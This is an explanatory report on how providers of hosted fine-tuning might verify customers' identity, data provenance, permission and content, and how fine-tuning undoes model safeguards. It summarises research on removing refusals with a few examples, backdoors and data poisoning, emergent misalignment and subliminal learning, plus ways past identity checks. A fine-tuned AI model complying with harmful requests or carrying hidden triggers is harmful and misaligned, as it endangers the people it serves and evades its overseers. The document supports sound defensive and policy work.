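# Verifying who supplies training data, and with what permission, before a powerful AI model is customized

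## What is model customization, and what would it mean to verify the data behind it?

Model customization is the further training of a finished AI model to fit one customer's work. A large language model, like those behind ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, has broad skills in writing, translation and programming after its original training. An insurer may want something narrower, such as a model that sorts incoming claims into the insurer's own categories. Written instructions can achieve some of this. If they aren't enough, the customer can supply examples of the work done well, and further training on this smaller dataset, called fine-tuning, makes the model's output more like those examples. Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, or weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so the new behavior persists from one conversation to the next.

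The provider is the company that runs the model and carries out the training, and the customer is the person or organization that supplies the data and uses the result. Customers who fine-tune a model have more influence over it than ordinary users, who can only type requests. A small amount of bad data can undo the training that makes a model decline dangerous requests, so a provider has reason to find out whose data it is about to use. It can set up gates, which are checks that a job must pass before training starts or before the customer receives the customized model. Before training, the provider can use four kinds of gate: identity checks, the know-your-customer (KYC) rules used in banking, proof of where the data came from, and automatic screening of the data.

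### One job, from upload to release

OpenAI's developer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, describes a typical job. The customer first writes a training file in which each line holds one example, usually a prompt and the desired response. The file needs at least 10 examples, but OpenAI recommends starting with 50 and reports improvements with 50 to 100. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* advises using at least 100 to 500. A person could read a file of that size in a day. Some files are far larger, and OpenAI accepts up to 50,000 examples for one type of job.

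After uploading the file, the customer creates a job by naming the file, the base model and the training method. Two different checks can take place around this point, and "validation" can mean either. One checks that the file is well formed and usable, but such a file may still hold stolen, altered or harmful material. The other screens the content of the examples for safety. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* explains that automated screening begins when the customer starts a job, not when the file arrives. Once a file has passed, the customer can reuse it without delay.

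Training then runs through the file one or more times. Each full pass is called an epoch. OpenAI saves a checkpoint, a working copy of the model, at the end of each epoch and keeps the last three. Providers may adjust the whole model or only part of it. Google Cloud distinguishes full fine-tuning, which updates every parameter, from adapter tuning, which trains a relatively small set of parameters and combines them with the original model. Adapter tuning costs less and works with smaller datasets.

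After training, OpenAI tests the new model in 13 categories of harmful output, including advice on illicit acts, instructions for self-harm, threats, and sexual content involving minors. If failures in any category exceed its threshold, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which categories failed. This information can help customers repair a dataset, but dishonest customers receive it too. A customer can also pause a reinforcement job and use the partly trained model, which OpenAI screens as well.

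A model that passes gets an identifier, which the customer's software uses to send it requests through OpenAI's application programming interface (API), the same channel that serves the standard models. Google's service deploys the tuned model to an endpoint, a private address for requests, inside the customer's cloud project. In both cases the provider runs the model and the customer receives its answers. Unless the customer builds the model into a public product, hardly anyone else will see how it behaves, and complaints may never reveal its faults as they do with public chatbots.

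OpenAI's guide includes no step in which the customer records where the examples came from or who agreed to their use. It recommends historical, expert and logged data, and leaves the customer to find it.

### Three methods of training

The job above uses supervised fine-tuning, in which the customer provides examples of the right response and training makes the model more likely to produce similar ones. It suits tasks with a clear correct output, such as classifying text or writing in a fixed format.

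In preference tuning, each example holds a prompt and two responses, one marked as better. Training moves the model toward the preferred response and away from the other. Companies use preference tuning for qualities that are easier to recognize than to define, such as tone. A common version is direct preference optimization, or DPO. The labels determine which way training pushes the model, so swapping them throughout a file reverses the effect without changing a sentence of the prompts or responses.

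In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies prompts and a grader, which is a program or another AI model that scores responses. The model being customized doesn't train directly on example answers. Instead, the platform samples several responses to each prompt, scores them with the grader, adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely, and repeats the cycle. According to Google Cloud, a few dozen to a few hundred prompts are often enough, and a customer can combine up to 16 scoring functions.

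Verifying "the data" is harder to define for this last method, because the model writes its own training text during the job and the customer specifies what it should learn mainly through the grader. A customer could pair harmless chemistry questions with a grader that rewards dangerous detail. One of Google's options sends each candidate response to a web address where the customer's own scoring code runs. A provider that traced every prompt to a respectable source but ignored the grader would miss the more important part of the input.

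### Hosted and open-weight models

Gates of this kind work only for a hosted model, one that runs on the provider's machines. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and fine-tune them on other hardware, where the developer cannot control the data.

Thinking Machines, the AI company led by Mira Murati, sells fine-tuning through a service called Tinker and also publishes open-weight models. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* places hosted fine-tuning between ordinary access and the release of weights. Hosted fine-tuning allows more misuse than ordinary access because customers can alter the model. The provider can still monitor usage, maintain safeguards and revoke access, whereas releasing weights is irreversible.

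A company can offer the same model through a hosted fine-tuning service and as downloadable weights. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that Thinking Machines' Inkling model went live for fine-tuning on Tinker while its full weights were available for download. Someone turned away by Tinker could therefore train Inkling elsewhere. Access checks on a hosted service matter most when neither the same model nor one about as capable can be downloaded.

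### Four questions about a dataset

"Verified data" can mean several things. Suppose a hospital group wants a model that drafts discharge letters, and it uploads 5,000 old letters as examples. The provider might want to know:

- **Who is the customer?** Is the hospital group a real organization, and does the person using its account act for it?
- **Where did the data come from?** Did the letters come out of the hospital's own records system, and has anyone changed them since?
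- **Who permitted this use?** Did someone with the right to decide allow an outside company to train a model on them?
- **What does the data contain?** Would any of the letters teach the model something harmful?

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. The hospital may be who it says it is but have bought the letters from a broker. The letters may be authentic, with an unbroken record back to the ward, but the patients may have agreed to their use only for treatment. A toxicology laboratory with a confirmed identity and every permission in order might upload its own archive, and that archive might include working instructions for making a poison.

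Identity checks and know-your-customer (KYC) rules address the first question. An identity check tests whether a person or organization is who it says it is. KYC also covers who controls the customer and what the customer wants, and it continues after the account opens. The second question concerns provenance, the record of where data came from and what was done to it. Data screening addresses the fourth question, the only one of the four that a provider can try to answer from the file alone.

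Permission is easy to overlook when checking the data's provenance and the supplier's identity. An authorized source is a named party entitled to supply the data and to permit its use for the specific training planned. A publisher may have the right to sell articles to readers but not to license them for machine learning, and a patient's consent to medical research may not extend to a commercial model. An authorized source could give an attestation, which is a signed statement that something about the data is true. Its value depends on whether the signer had the authority it describes, which cryptography cannot establish.

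Machine-written data complicates the second and third questions further. OpenAI's guide suggests collecting answers from a large model and using them to train a smaller one. Microsoft offers to generate synthetic training examples from documents a customer uploads. A full record of such a dataset would have to name the documents, the model that rewrote them and the instructions it followed. Using the dataset might require permission from the owner of the documents and from the company whose model produced the text.

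### Four threats, and the gates that bear on them

What a gate is worth depends on what has gone wrong. Four cases cover most of the ground:

1. **A dishonest customer** fine-tunes a model to help with harm or to act against the people who will use it.
2. **A hijacked account** lets an intruder do the same under an honest customer's name.
3. **Upstream tampering** reaches an honest customer whose dataset someone altered earlier, at a data vendor, on a public website or inside the customer's own systems.
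4. **Missing rights** arise when an honest customer uploads data that it had no authority to use in this way.

*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead sorts attackers by what they can access. Some can slip malicious examples into training data, which is the most common assumption in the research literature. Others can edit a model's parameters directly, or publish a corrupted adapter for people to download. The last group can only upload data to a fine-tuning service and observe the results. Dishonest customers and account thieves belong to this last group, while upstream tampering matches the first. Attackers who edit parameters or distribute adapters mostly work outside the hosted job, where a provider's checks can do little to stop them. The scheme does not cover data used without the necessary rights, because nobody is attacking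 the model in that case. The harm falls on whoever owns the data or appears in it.

Upstream tampering needs particular care because the customer is also a victim and will answer every question truthfully. The attacker may want to plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model behave as the attacker chose when a trigger appears and normally otherwise. Li and colleagues describe triggers that range from single words to long text templates, themes and cues that work across languages. Someone who reads the training examples one at a time may notice nothing odd.

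The table lists the four gates against the four threats. "Signed" means that a file has a cryptographic signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce and which no longer matches if anyone changes the file.

| Threat | Identity check | KYC rules | Proof of source and permission | Data screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonest customer | Puts a name to the job; reveals nothing about intent | May expose a false purpose or a hidden owner | Weak, since the customer may truly be the source of the bad data | Direct, where the harm shows in the examples |
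| Hijacked account | Helps only if the provider repeats it when a job starts | Continued monitoring may pick up a change in behavior | Helps if the intruder lacks the owner's signing key | Same as for a dishonest customer |
| Upstream tampering | No help | Little help | Direct, if the source signed the data before the tampering | Partial, since poisoned examples can look harmless |
| Missing rights | Names someone to hold responsible | Little help | Direct, if the true rights holder signed the permission | Little help, apart from spotting personal data or known texts |

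Of the checks in the table, proof of source works best against tampering and missing rights, where the customer means well. It helps least against a customer who writes harmful examples and truthfully signs them as its own work. A provider worried mainly about deliberate misuse would get more from the other columns. For a bank or hospital worried about receiving a corrupted dataset, that ranking is nearly reversed.

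The table does not cover one problem. Li and colleagues found in their own experiments that entirely benign examples can weaken the safety training of a model already tuned to follow instructions. This can happen even when the customer is honest, the source is sound, the permission is valid and the content is clean. Only a test of the finished model, such as OpenAI's test across 13 categories, might detect the damage.

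### Who offers customization in late 2026

OpenAI is ending self-serve fine-tuning in three steps, according to the timetable it publishes with its list of retiring models. On 7 May 2026, it stopped organizations that had never run fine-tuning from creating jobs. On 2 July 2026, it extended the restriction to organizations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Active customers can no longer create new jobs from 6 January 2027.

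Models already fine-tuned stay available until OpenAI retires their base models. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, two of the three models that OpenAI lists for supervised fine-tuning, shut down on 14 January 2027, along with their fine-tuned versions. A customer who trains one in the first days of January will have little more than a week's ordinary use of it. OpenAI's timetable also means that a stranger can no longer sign up and start training, so a malicious outsider would need an established customer's account.

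Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Foundry platform, still lets customers customize them. *Showing tag results for reinforcement fine-tuning*, an index of posts on Microsoft's developer blog, lists reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 in May 2026 at "gated" general availability, meaning access is restricted. In April 2026, Microsoft (2026) expanded training of OpenAI's o4-mini to more than a dozen regions. For the older GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, davevoutila (2026), in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* on the Foundry blog, extended training for current customers only. According to the same post, Microsoft lets fine-tuned models stay in service after their base models retire, so a customized model can last longer there than at OpenAI. Foundry also hosts fine-tuning of open-weight models, including Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

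Google made supervised fine-tuning generally available for three Gemini 3 models on 19 October 2026 and for Gemini 3.8 Flash on 20 November, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* lists Gemini 3.5 Flash as supporting reinforcement fine-tuning. Google also released four general-purpose Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, but its tuning announcements from those weeks cover only the Gemini 3 generation.

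Amazon has a similar gap between the models customers can use and the ones they can train. *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*, from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, lists several of Amazon's own Nova models, two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, and a single text model from Anthropic, Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024. For reinforcement fine-tuning, AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists Nova 2 Lite and two open-weight models. SageMaker, a separate Amazon service, added 12 open-weight models in March 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026). Many of the models that hosted fine-tuning now covers are therefore smaller or older proprietary models, or models that customers could download anyway.

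The French company Mistral has moved away from self-serve fine-tuning. Mistral's *Text & Vision Fine-tuning* carries a notice that the feature is deprecated and no longer actively supported. The company instead promotes Forge, a training platform that VentureBeat describes as a product for enterprises and governments. A provider that negotiates a contract with each customer will probably learn more about who its customers are than one that accepts sign-ups online, even if the process isn't called KYC.

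Thinking Machines, by contrast, ended the waitlist for its Tinker service and opened it to everybody, according to its *Tinker* announcement. Its *Model Lineup* lists 22 open-weight models from five developers, ranging from about a billion parameters to about a trillion for the largest, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Inkling joined them in July 2026, and by late November LLMReference, a site that tracks model offerings, listed a successor, Inkling 2 Mini. Tinker's customers can bring their own training loops and data. A customer who controls the loop can decide what to send next during training, so the provider may have no finished file to inspect beforehand.

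## What can a malicious customer gain by fine-tuning a model?

The main gain is a capable model that no longer refuses dangerous requests. Safety training teaches a model to refuse, but it often leaves the dangerous knowledge in place. Users can sometimes get around a refusal with a jailbreak, a prompt worded to defeat the safety training, but jailbreaks tend to make the answers worse. Fine-tuning can avoid that loss. In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) removed the safeguards of hosted models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for an average of about $50 per job. Of the four OpenAI models they checked for side effects, three scored about as well as before on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, and GPT-4.1 mini scored worse.

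Fine-tuning seems to add much less in the way of new ability. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained the company's open-weight model, gpt-oss, to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and hacking tasks. The fine-tuned model still fell short of o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" capability level in both fields. If that holds more widely, the danger of a customized model depends mostly on what the original could already do, and it rises with each stronger model that a provider opens to fine-tuning.

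### From GPT-3.5 Turbo to newer models

The best-known demonstration is *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), in which Qi, Zeng and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful requests paired with harmful answers. The training ran for five epochs and cost less than $0.20. They then gave the model 330 harmful instructions from 11 categories and had GPT-4 grade the answers from 1 to 5. The share of answers with the worst grade rose from 1.8% before fine-tuning to 88.8% after. None of the 330 instructions appeared in the training examples, so the model had learned to comply with harmful requests in general.

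Qi and colleagues also wrote ten examples that encouraged obedience in general terms and contained no toxic content. Fine-tuning on them raised the rate of harmful answers from zero to 87.3%. OpenAI's checks at the time stopped neither fine-tuning job. The researchers told the company about their results before publishing. In a policy brief on the study, Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) argued that hosted fine-tuning brings the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones.

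Those numbers come from a model and checks that are now three years old, but more recent tests have found similar weaknesses. In *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs*, Yoon, Jeung and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on ten harmless preference examples, the smallest number that OpenAI accepts. The job cost $1.70, and the model then complied with 70.2% of harmful requests, more than ten times its original rate. OpenAI's service did consistently block an older attack that the researchers tried on the GPT-4.1 models, so its checks had improved in one respect.

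Microsoft (2026) needed even less data, only a single, fairly mild prompt. Its researchers used a form of reinforcement fine-tuning and changed what the training rewarded. This weakened the safeguards of all 15 open-weight models they reported on, the largest of which has 20 billion parameters. In one model they examined in detail, compliance with harmful requests rose in every category of the benchmark, though most categories were unrelated to the prompt.

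None of these tests covers the Gemini 3 models that Google now lets customers tune. But Murphy and colleagues found that newer models were in several cases more vulnerable than older ones, so there is little reason to expect that the problem has gone away by itself.

### Why so little data is enough

Companies use thousands or even millions of examples to make a model safe, yet ten can undo the work. One explanation is that safety training mainly changes how an answer begins. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared safety-trained models with the raw versions they came from and found that they differed most in the first few tokens, the words or word fragments that a model produces one at a time. The chat version of Meta's Llama 2 began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

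Much of a chat model's safety depends on the first few words of its answer. When the researchers forced the base Llama 2 model, which had received no safety training, to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. The model had learned from ordinary text that a refusal usually continues as a refusal. Likewise, an answer that begins by complying will probably go on complying. Safety training gives a model little practice at recovering from a bad start, because a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never starts badly. Fine-tuning therefore only has to change the opening. In the same study, six parameter updates raised the chat model's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%.

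A second explanation is that a model learns first from an enormous body of text and only later from a much smaller set of safety examples. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) presents evidence that further training makes a model forget the smaller set faster and return toward the behavior it learned from the larger one. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models first trained on more data.

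Guo, Chen and colleagues give the most detailed account of how fine-tuning weakens refusals in *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026). They argue that a model detects harmful requests in its middle layers, and that a narrow pathway near the output turns this detection into a refusal. Fine-tuning disrupts the pathway but leaves detection largely intact. To test this, they copied internal activity between a safe model and its fine-tuned version, layer by layer, and found that the last layer had the most influence over whether the model refused. The account also explains why the damage is easy to repair. Training on a few safety examples restored refusals, and starting the answer with a refusal phrase halved the rate of harmful answers without further training.

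These explanations are compatible, and each implies that the weakness comes from how developers make models safe, so checking customers or their data cannot correct it. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) still describes deeper safety training as an open challenge.

### Harmless data can weaken safeguards by accident

If a narrow pathway controls refusals, ordinary training may disturb it too. Qi and colleagues tested the effect of ordinary training in 2023 with Alpaca, a widely used public set of everyday instructions and answers. One epoch of training raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers from 5.5% to 31.8%. With Dolly, a similar dataset, the rate rose from 4.5% to 23.9%. These increases are much smaller than those from deliberate attacks, but a customer who trains on such data has done nothing wrong and has no reason to suspect a problem.

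Guo and colleagues found larger effects after fine-tuning models on only 100 harmless examples. Models that had refused nearly all harmful requests then complied with up to 85.7% of them, while accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%. A customer who tested the model on its intended task might notice little change.

Removing a few troublesome examples from a harmless file may not prevent fine-tuning from damaging a model's safety. Earlier researchers had suggested that certain examples pull the model's parameters in a direction that conflicts with safety. Guo and colleagues compared the examples that conflicted most, those that conflicted least and a random selection, and found that all three did comparable damage. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) offers a reason. Training on an unrelated task, such as mathematics problems, may at first barely change the parameters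 that matter for safety, but the path of training then curves toward them. Inspecting each example's immediate effect would miss this later change.

A customer can also weaken safeguards while pursuing a sensible goal, such as stopping a model from refusing innocent questions because they contain an alarming word. Yoon and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model for this purpose. Its refusals of safe questions fell from 8.8% to 0.4%, but its compliance with harmful requests rose from 11.3% to 87.3%.

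The damage is hard to predict. Li and colleagues ran many attacks under the same conditions and found that success depended heavily on the model, but did not rise or fall steadily with model size. Adding safety examples to the customer's data helps somewhat. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on the Alpaca dataset raised its rate of harmful answers from 5.5% to 31.8%. When they mixed 500 safety examples into the dataset, the rate was 19.7%.

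### Narrow training can cause broad misbehavior

A customer may want a model that works against its users, such as a coding assistant that leaves security holes. Such training can also affect the model's behavior far outside the subject it was trained on. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered only with insecure code, with no comment on its flaws. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also produced claims that AI should enslave humans and gave violent or illegal advice in reply to innocent questions.

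The researchers call this emergent misalignment. On eight selected questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original gave none. The rate for the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 was about 50%. The fine-tuned GPT-4o's rate was only 6% on a broader set of 48 questions, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026).

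This broad misbehavior differs from the loss of refusals. The models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests, while models trained to comply with such requests did not show the same broad misbehavior. Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code, for example to teach a security class. That model did not show the broad misbehavior, so the researchers suggest that the effect depends on the intent the examples imply.

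Fine-tuning a model on bad code can lead it to praise dictators. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* traces this effect to a pattern of internal activity, or "persona", that exists before any fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on narrowly bad data from four unrelated fields drew on the same pattern. Suppressing it during training cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to a model that had not been fine-tuned produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

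Researchers disagree about how often emergent misalignment occurs in practice. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both very large. Models usually learned the intended task before they began to misbehave, so stopping training early mostly avoided the problem. Betley and colleagues had doubted that this would work, based on their tests of one Qwen model. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the effect but found it very sensitive to superficial features of the data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found, across eight open-weight models and thirteen datasets, that two models with the same overall rate of misalignment can misbehave in quite different ways.

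Early stopping offers some reassurance to an honest customer, but less protection against a dishonest one, who has no reason to stop early. Emergent misalignment also has drawbacks for an attacker. It appears to require mostly bad examples in the training file, at least 75% in one experiment that Betley and colleagues cite, and it can produce behavior that attracts attention, such as praising Nazis. But they also found that training can hide the misbehavior behind a backdoor, which would make it much harder to notice.

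### Data with no visible meaning can carry a trait

In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from examples that show a reader no sign of it, whereas an expert could have found the flaws in the insecure-code experiment. *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a Nature Asia press release, summarizes the main study, by Alex Cloud and colleagues. They instructed one copy of GPT-4.1, the "teacher", to love a particular animal or tree, and had it produce data consisting only of numbers. They then fine-tuned another copy, the "student", on those numbers. The student named the teacher's favorite more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favorite.

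The researchers repeated the owl experiment with a misaligned teacher. Although they removed numbers with negative associations, the student still produced harmful answers. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student can also pick up traits related to the teacher's, so knowing the teacher's preferences might not be enough to predict the result exactly.

Subliminal learning occurs mainly when teacher and student are the same model. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found it fragile in open-weight models. It appeared when they trained a small adapter with LoRA, a common method, and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the standing instructions given to the model. One student chose wolves 50.4% of the time under the instructions used in training, but 12.9% with no instructions, close to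 the ordinary rate of 8.9%.

Those results show that subliminal learning is an unreliable way to attack a model, but they do not rule it out on hosted services. Adapter tuning is a standard option on these services, and a customer can often get data from the model it plans to fine-tune. OpenAI does not publish enough about its training procedure to show whether the GPT-4.1 result depends on an adapter.

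### From the content of the data to its source

If a provider can't tell from reading a file what the data will do to a model, it has reason to ask where the file came from and who vouches for it. The case is strongest for subliminal learning, where two lists of numbers may look equally harmless and the provider needs to know which model produced each list and under what instructions. Only a record from whoever ran that model could supply this information, because pointwise screening judges only the examples themselves, one at a time.

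The argument is weaker for the other findings. A reputable software company might upload its own old code, full of security holes that nobody had noticed. The source would be honest and the record accurate, but neither fact determines how the model will respond to training. The same is true of harmless data that weakens refusals. Someone who vouches for data can say how it was produced, but predicting its effect on the model would take an experiment.

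The over-refusal example is harder still, because an honest business and a criminal could submit the same ten preference pairs and get equally permissive models. Knowing that the business wrote its own examples would not make its model any safer. The two customers differ in what they would do with their models, so here the provider needs to know about the customer more than about the data.

Asking for a source guards against tampering and may also deter people from designing harmful datasets anonymously. How much this reduces harm is unknown, because none of the experiments above compared data from accountable sources with data from anonymous ones.

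### Have criminals done this through a provider's service?

All the cases above were tests by researchers. A limited search of news reports found no public case of a criminal or hostile group using a provider's service to fine-tune a model for harm. The search did not cover AI companies' own reports on misuse, which may describe such cases.

The lack of known cases is weak evidence that none exist. Usually only its owner can use a customized model, and a provider that closes a suspicious account doesn't have to announce it. Many would-be attackers may also have found an easier route. The website of abliteration.ai, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, sells access to "unrestricted" models, including a version of the open-weight GLM-5.3. It markets them to security testers, researchers and defense contractors, and nothing on the page shows that anyone has misused them. But buyers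 there can get a model without refusals without preparing a dataset or submitting a fine-tuning job.

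## How do providers check a customer's identity, and how have the checks failed?

Many online services let customers open an account with just an email address and a payment card, which reveal little about who the customer is. An identity check requires stronger evidence, usually a government document and a live picture of its holder's face. OpenAI began asking some API customers for this evidence in April 2025, and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, began asking some of its users a year later. Both companies use Persona, which specializes in such checks.

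### From a passport to a verified account

OpenAI's check starts with an original, physical ID issued by a government, according to the company's current help page, *API Organization Verification*. The ID must be unexpired and show a full name, a date of birth and a clear portrait. OpenAI rejects photocopies, screenshots, scans and digital driver's licenses, presumably because a copy can hide signs of tampering.

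Anyone who has found or stolen a passport can photograph it, so the customer may also have to take a selfie. Software looks for signs that a live person is in front of the camera, which is called liveness detection. *AI巨头收紧身份验证* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site 虎嗅网, describes ChatGPT users turning their heads and blinking for a similar check of their age. The software then scores how closely the selfie matches the portrait on the document. DL News reports that Persona also screens OpenAI's users against sanctions lists and records of people linked to terrorism, cybercrime and other financial crimes.

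If every check passes, the provider marks the account as verified. After that, it assumes the same person is using it, without checking their face each time someone signs in or a program sends a request.

To verify an organization, OpenAI asks for its legal name, address and official business documents. It may also ask for a tax or registration number and for proof that the person filling in the form is authorized to do so, and it can compare the answers with government registers. OpenAI treats this business verification as separate from the check on a person, and some of its products require only one of the two. A "verified" customer may therefore be a company that OpenAI has found in a register, or an account for which one person has shown a passport.

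### OpenAI's verified organizations

OpenAI introduced the check on organizations in April 2025 and said that a small minority of developers were deliberately breaking its usage policies. IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a 'first step,' say analysts* reports that the original rules required a government ID from a supported country and that each ID could verify only one organization every 90 days. Organizations that passed gained access to advanced models and other features, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025).

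OpenAI's help page no longer lists the 90-day limit, under which one person could verify about four organizations a year. An individual can now verify only one account or organization, and OpenAI may block people who attempt more. Taken literally, the new rule is stricter, since it sets no date when an identity document can be used again.

Either version of the limit makes accounts hard to collect in bulk. Someone who wants 1,000 verified organizations at once needs 1,000 people with documents, and 虎嗅网 describes the limit as a way to stop people from hoarding accounts and reselling access. The limit does much less against malicious fine-tuning, which may take only one account and one cheap job.

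OpenAI offered reinforcement fine-tuning of its o4-mini model only to verified organizations. At the same time, it offered supervised fine-tuning of another model, GPT-4.1 nano, to every paying tier of customer, according to McKay in *OpenAI Brings Reinforcement Fine-Tuning and GPT-4.1 Nano Fine-Tuning in the API*. The strictness of the check therefore depended on the training method and the model, and a customer who didn't want to show a passport could still upload examples for GPT-4.1 nano.

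*OpenAI now has an RL API which is broadly accessible*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, reports that its author uploaded pictures of an ID and a face and passed the identity check immediately. The author thought that OpenAI might also require a certain level of past spending, but that spending $1,000 would be enough to reach the highest tier. That is a small sum for a criminal group, though perhaps not for a lone troublemaker.

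This use of the check has probably ended. OpenAI supported reinforcement fine-tuning only on o4-mini, and its *Deprecations* lists 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for that model and its fine-tuned versions.

### Anthropic's checks

Anthropic started checking identities in April 2026, in what it called a small number of cases, according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude*. The company requires a physical photo ID and may ask for a live selfie. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, users may be asked for ID when they try to use certain capabilities, during a routine "platform integrity" check, or as part of other safety and compliance measures. Anthropic doesn't list the capabilities, so users can't tell in advance which ones will require ID.

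The Anthropic privacy policy in force since 8 July 2026 applies to the Free, Pro and Max consumer plans, according to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID*. Business customers have separate agreements, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Privacy Policy Adds Age and Identity Verification Language for Claude Users*. Anthropic can also verify an organization by asking for its registration number and the ID of the person acting for it.

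These checks have little to do with fine-tuning so far. Customers fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku through their Amazon accounts, so Anthropic's checks on people who chat with Claude probably don't apply to those jobs.

In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic disabled both models worldwide, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*. One likely reason is that Anthropic had asked so few users for an identity document that it couldn't tell which were foreign nationals.

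Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) reported the second episode, in which Russian passport holders, including a paying subscriber in New Zealand, complained that they had lost their accounts after identity checks. Anthropic has not confirmed that nationality was the cause. But a passport shows its holder's nationality, and a provider could use that to exclude people who have done nothing wrong.

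### The privacy cost

To get an account verified, people hand over information that they can't easily change. Anthropic's policy on what it calls verification data covers the image of the ID, the details printed on it, such as the ID number and date of birth, and the user's picture, according to Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback*. It also covers measurements of the face, which US states can specially protect as biometric data. Illinois law penalizes companies $1,000 to $5,000 per violation for collecting such data without proper consent, and Facebook settled a class action under that law for $650 million in 2021, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*.

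Anthropic says that Persona holds the IDs and selfies on its own systems. Anthropic also says it looks at them only when necessary, for example to review an appeal, and doesn't train models on them. This keeps passports away from the AI company, but it also puts the documents of several companies' users in one place, because Persona's other clients include the game platform Roblox and the scooter company Lime.

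In February 2026, researchers found 2,456 of Persona's files openly accessible on a server authorized for US government use. Malwarebytes' *Age verification vendor Persona left frontend exposed, researchers say* reported that the software could run 269 different checks, including facial recognition against watchlists. It could also screen people against lists of politicians and others with public influence, according to Gioino (2026) in Fortune. Persona replied that the exposed domain had never served a federal customer and held no customer data. If so, the files revealed what the software can do but did not expose customers' identity documents.

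According to DL News, the researchers also alleged that Persona sends OpenAI users' data directly to government agencies. Part of their evidence was code that lets an operator file reports on suspicious people. This code shows that reporting is possible but doesn't prove that anyone has reported an OpenAI customer.

Some of the anger over Persona concerns age checks, which can be designed to be less intrusive. When ChatGPT checks whether someone is an adult, OpenAI receives only the answer, according to 虎嗅网. But if a check is meant to hold a customer responsible for a fine-tuning job, somebody has to keep a record that connects the account to a name, because the provider may need it months later if the customized model causes harm.

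### Forged documents and borrowed people

An attacker can try to pass the check with a forged document or a synthetic identity, which combines real and invented details to create a fictitious person. Image generators can supply the face. Requiring physical documents and live selfies makes this harder, but neither OpenAI's help page nor Anthropic's gives the number of forgeries that get through, so outsiders can't judge how well the checks work.

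Using a real person may be simpler. Someone who verifies an account for a friend, or for money, presents an authentic passport and the matching face, so the software has nothing fake to detect. Singal (2026) reported in *AI may be creating new fraudsters, not just enabling existing ones* that Socure, which sells fraud prevention, found offenders exploiting genuine identities to get past traditional checks. Socure has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the weakness follows from how the check works, regardless of Socure's figures.

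A customer on OpenAI's developer forum came across the same weakness. In a thread called *Organization Verification failed after identity verification*, the customer described inviting a new user who had never been through verification and making that user an owner of the organization. The new owner then verified the organization with a Canadian passport. Nothing in the account suggests bad intent, and companies do need to add owners, but a dishonest organization could recruit an owner just to pass the check.

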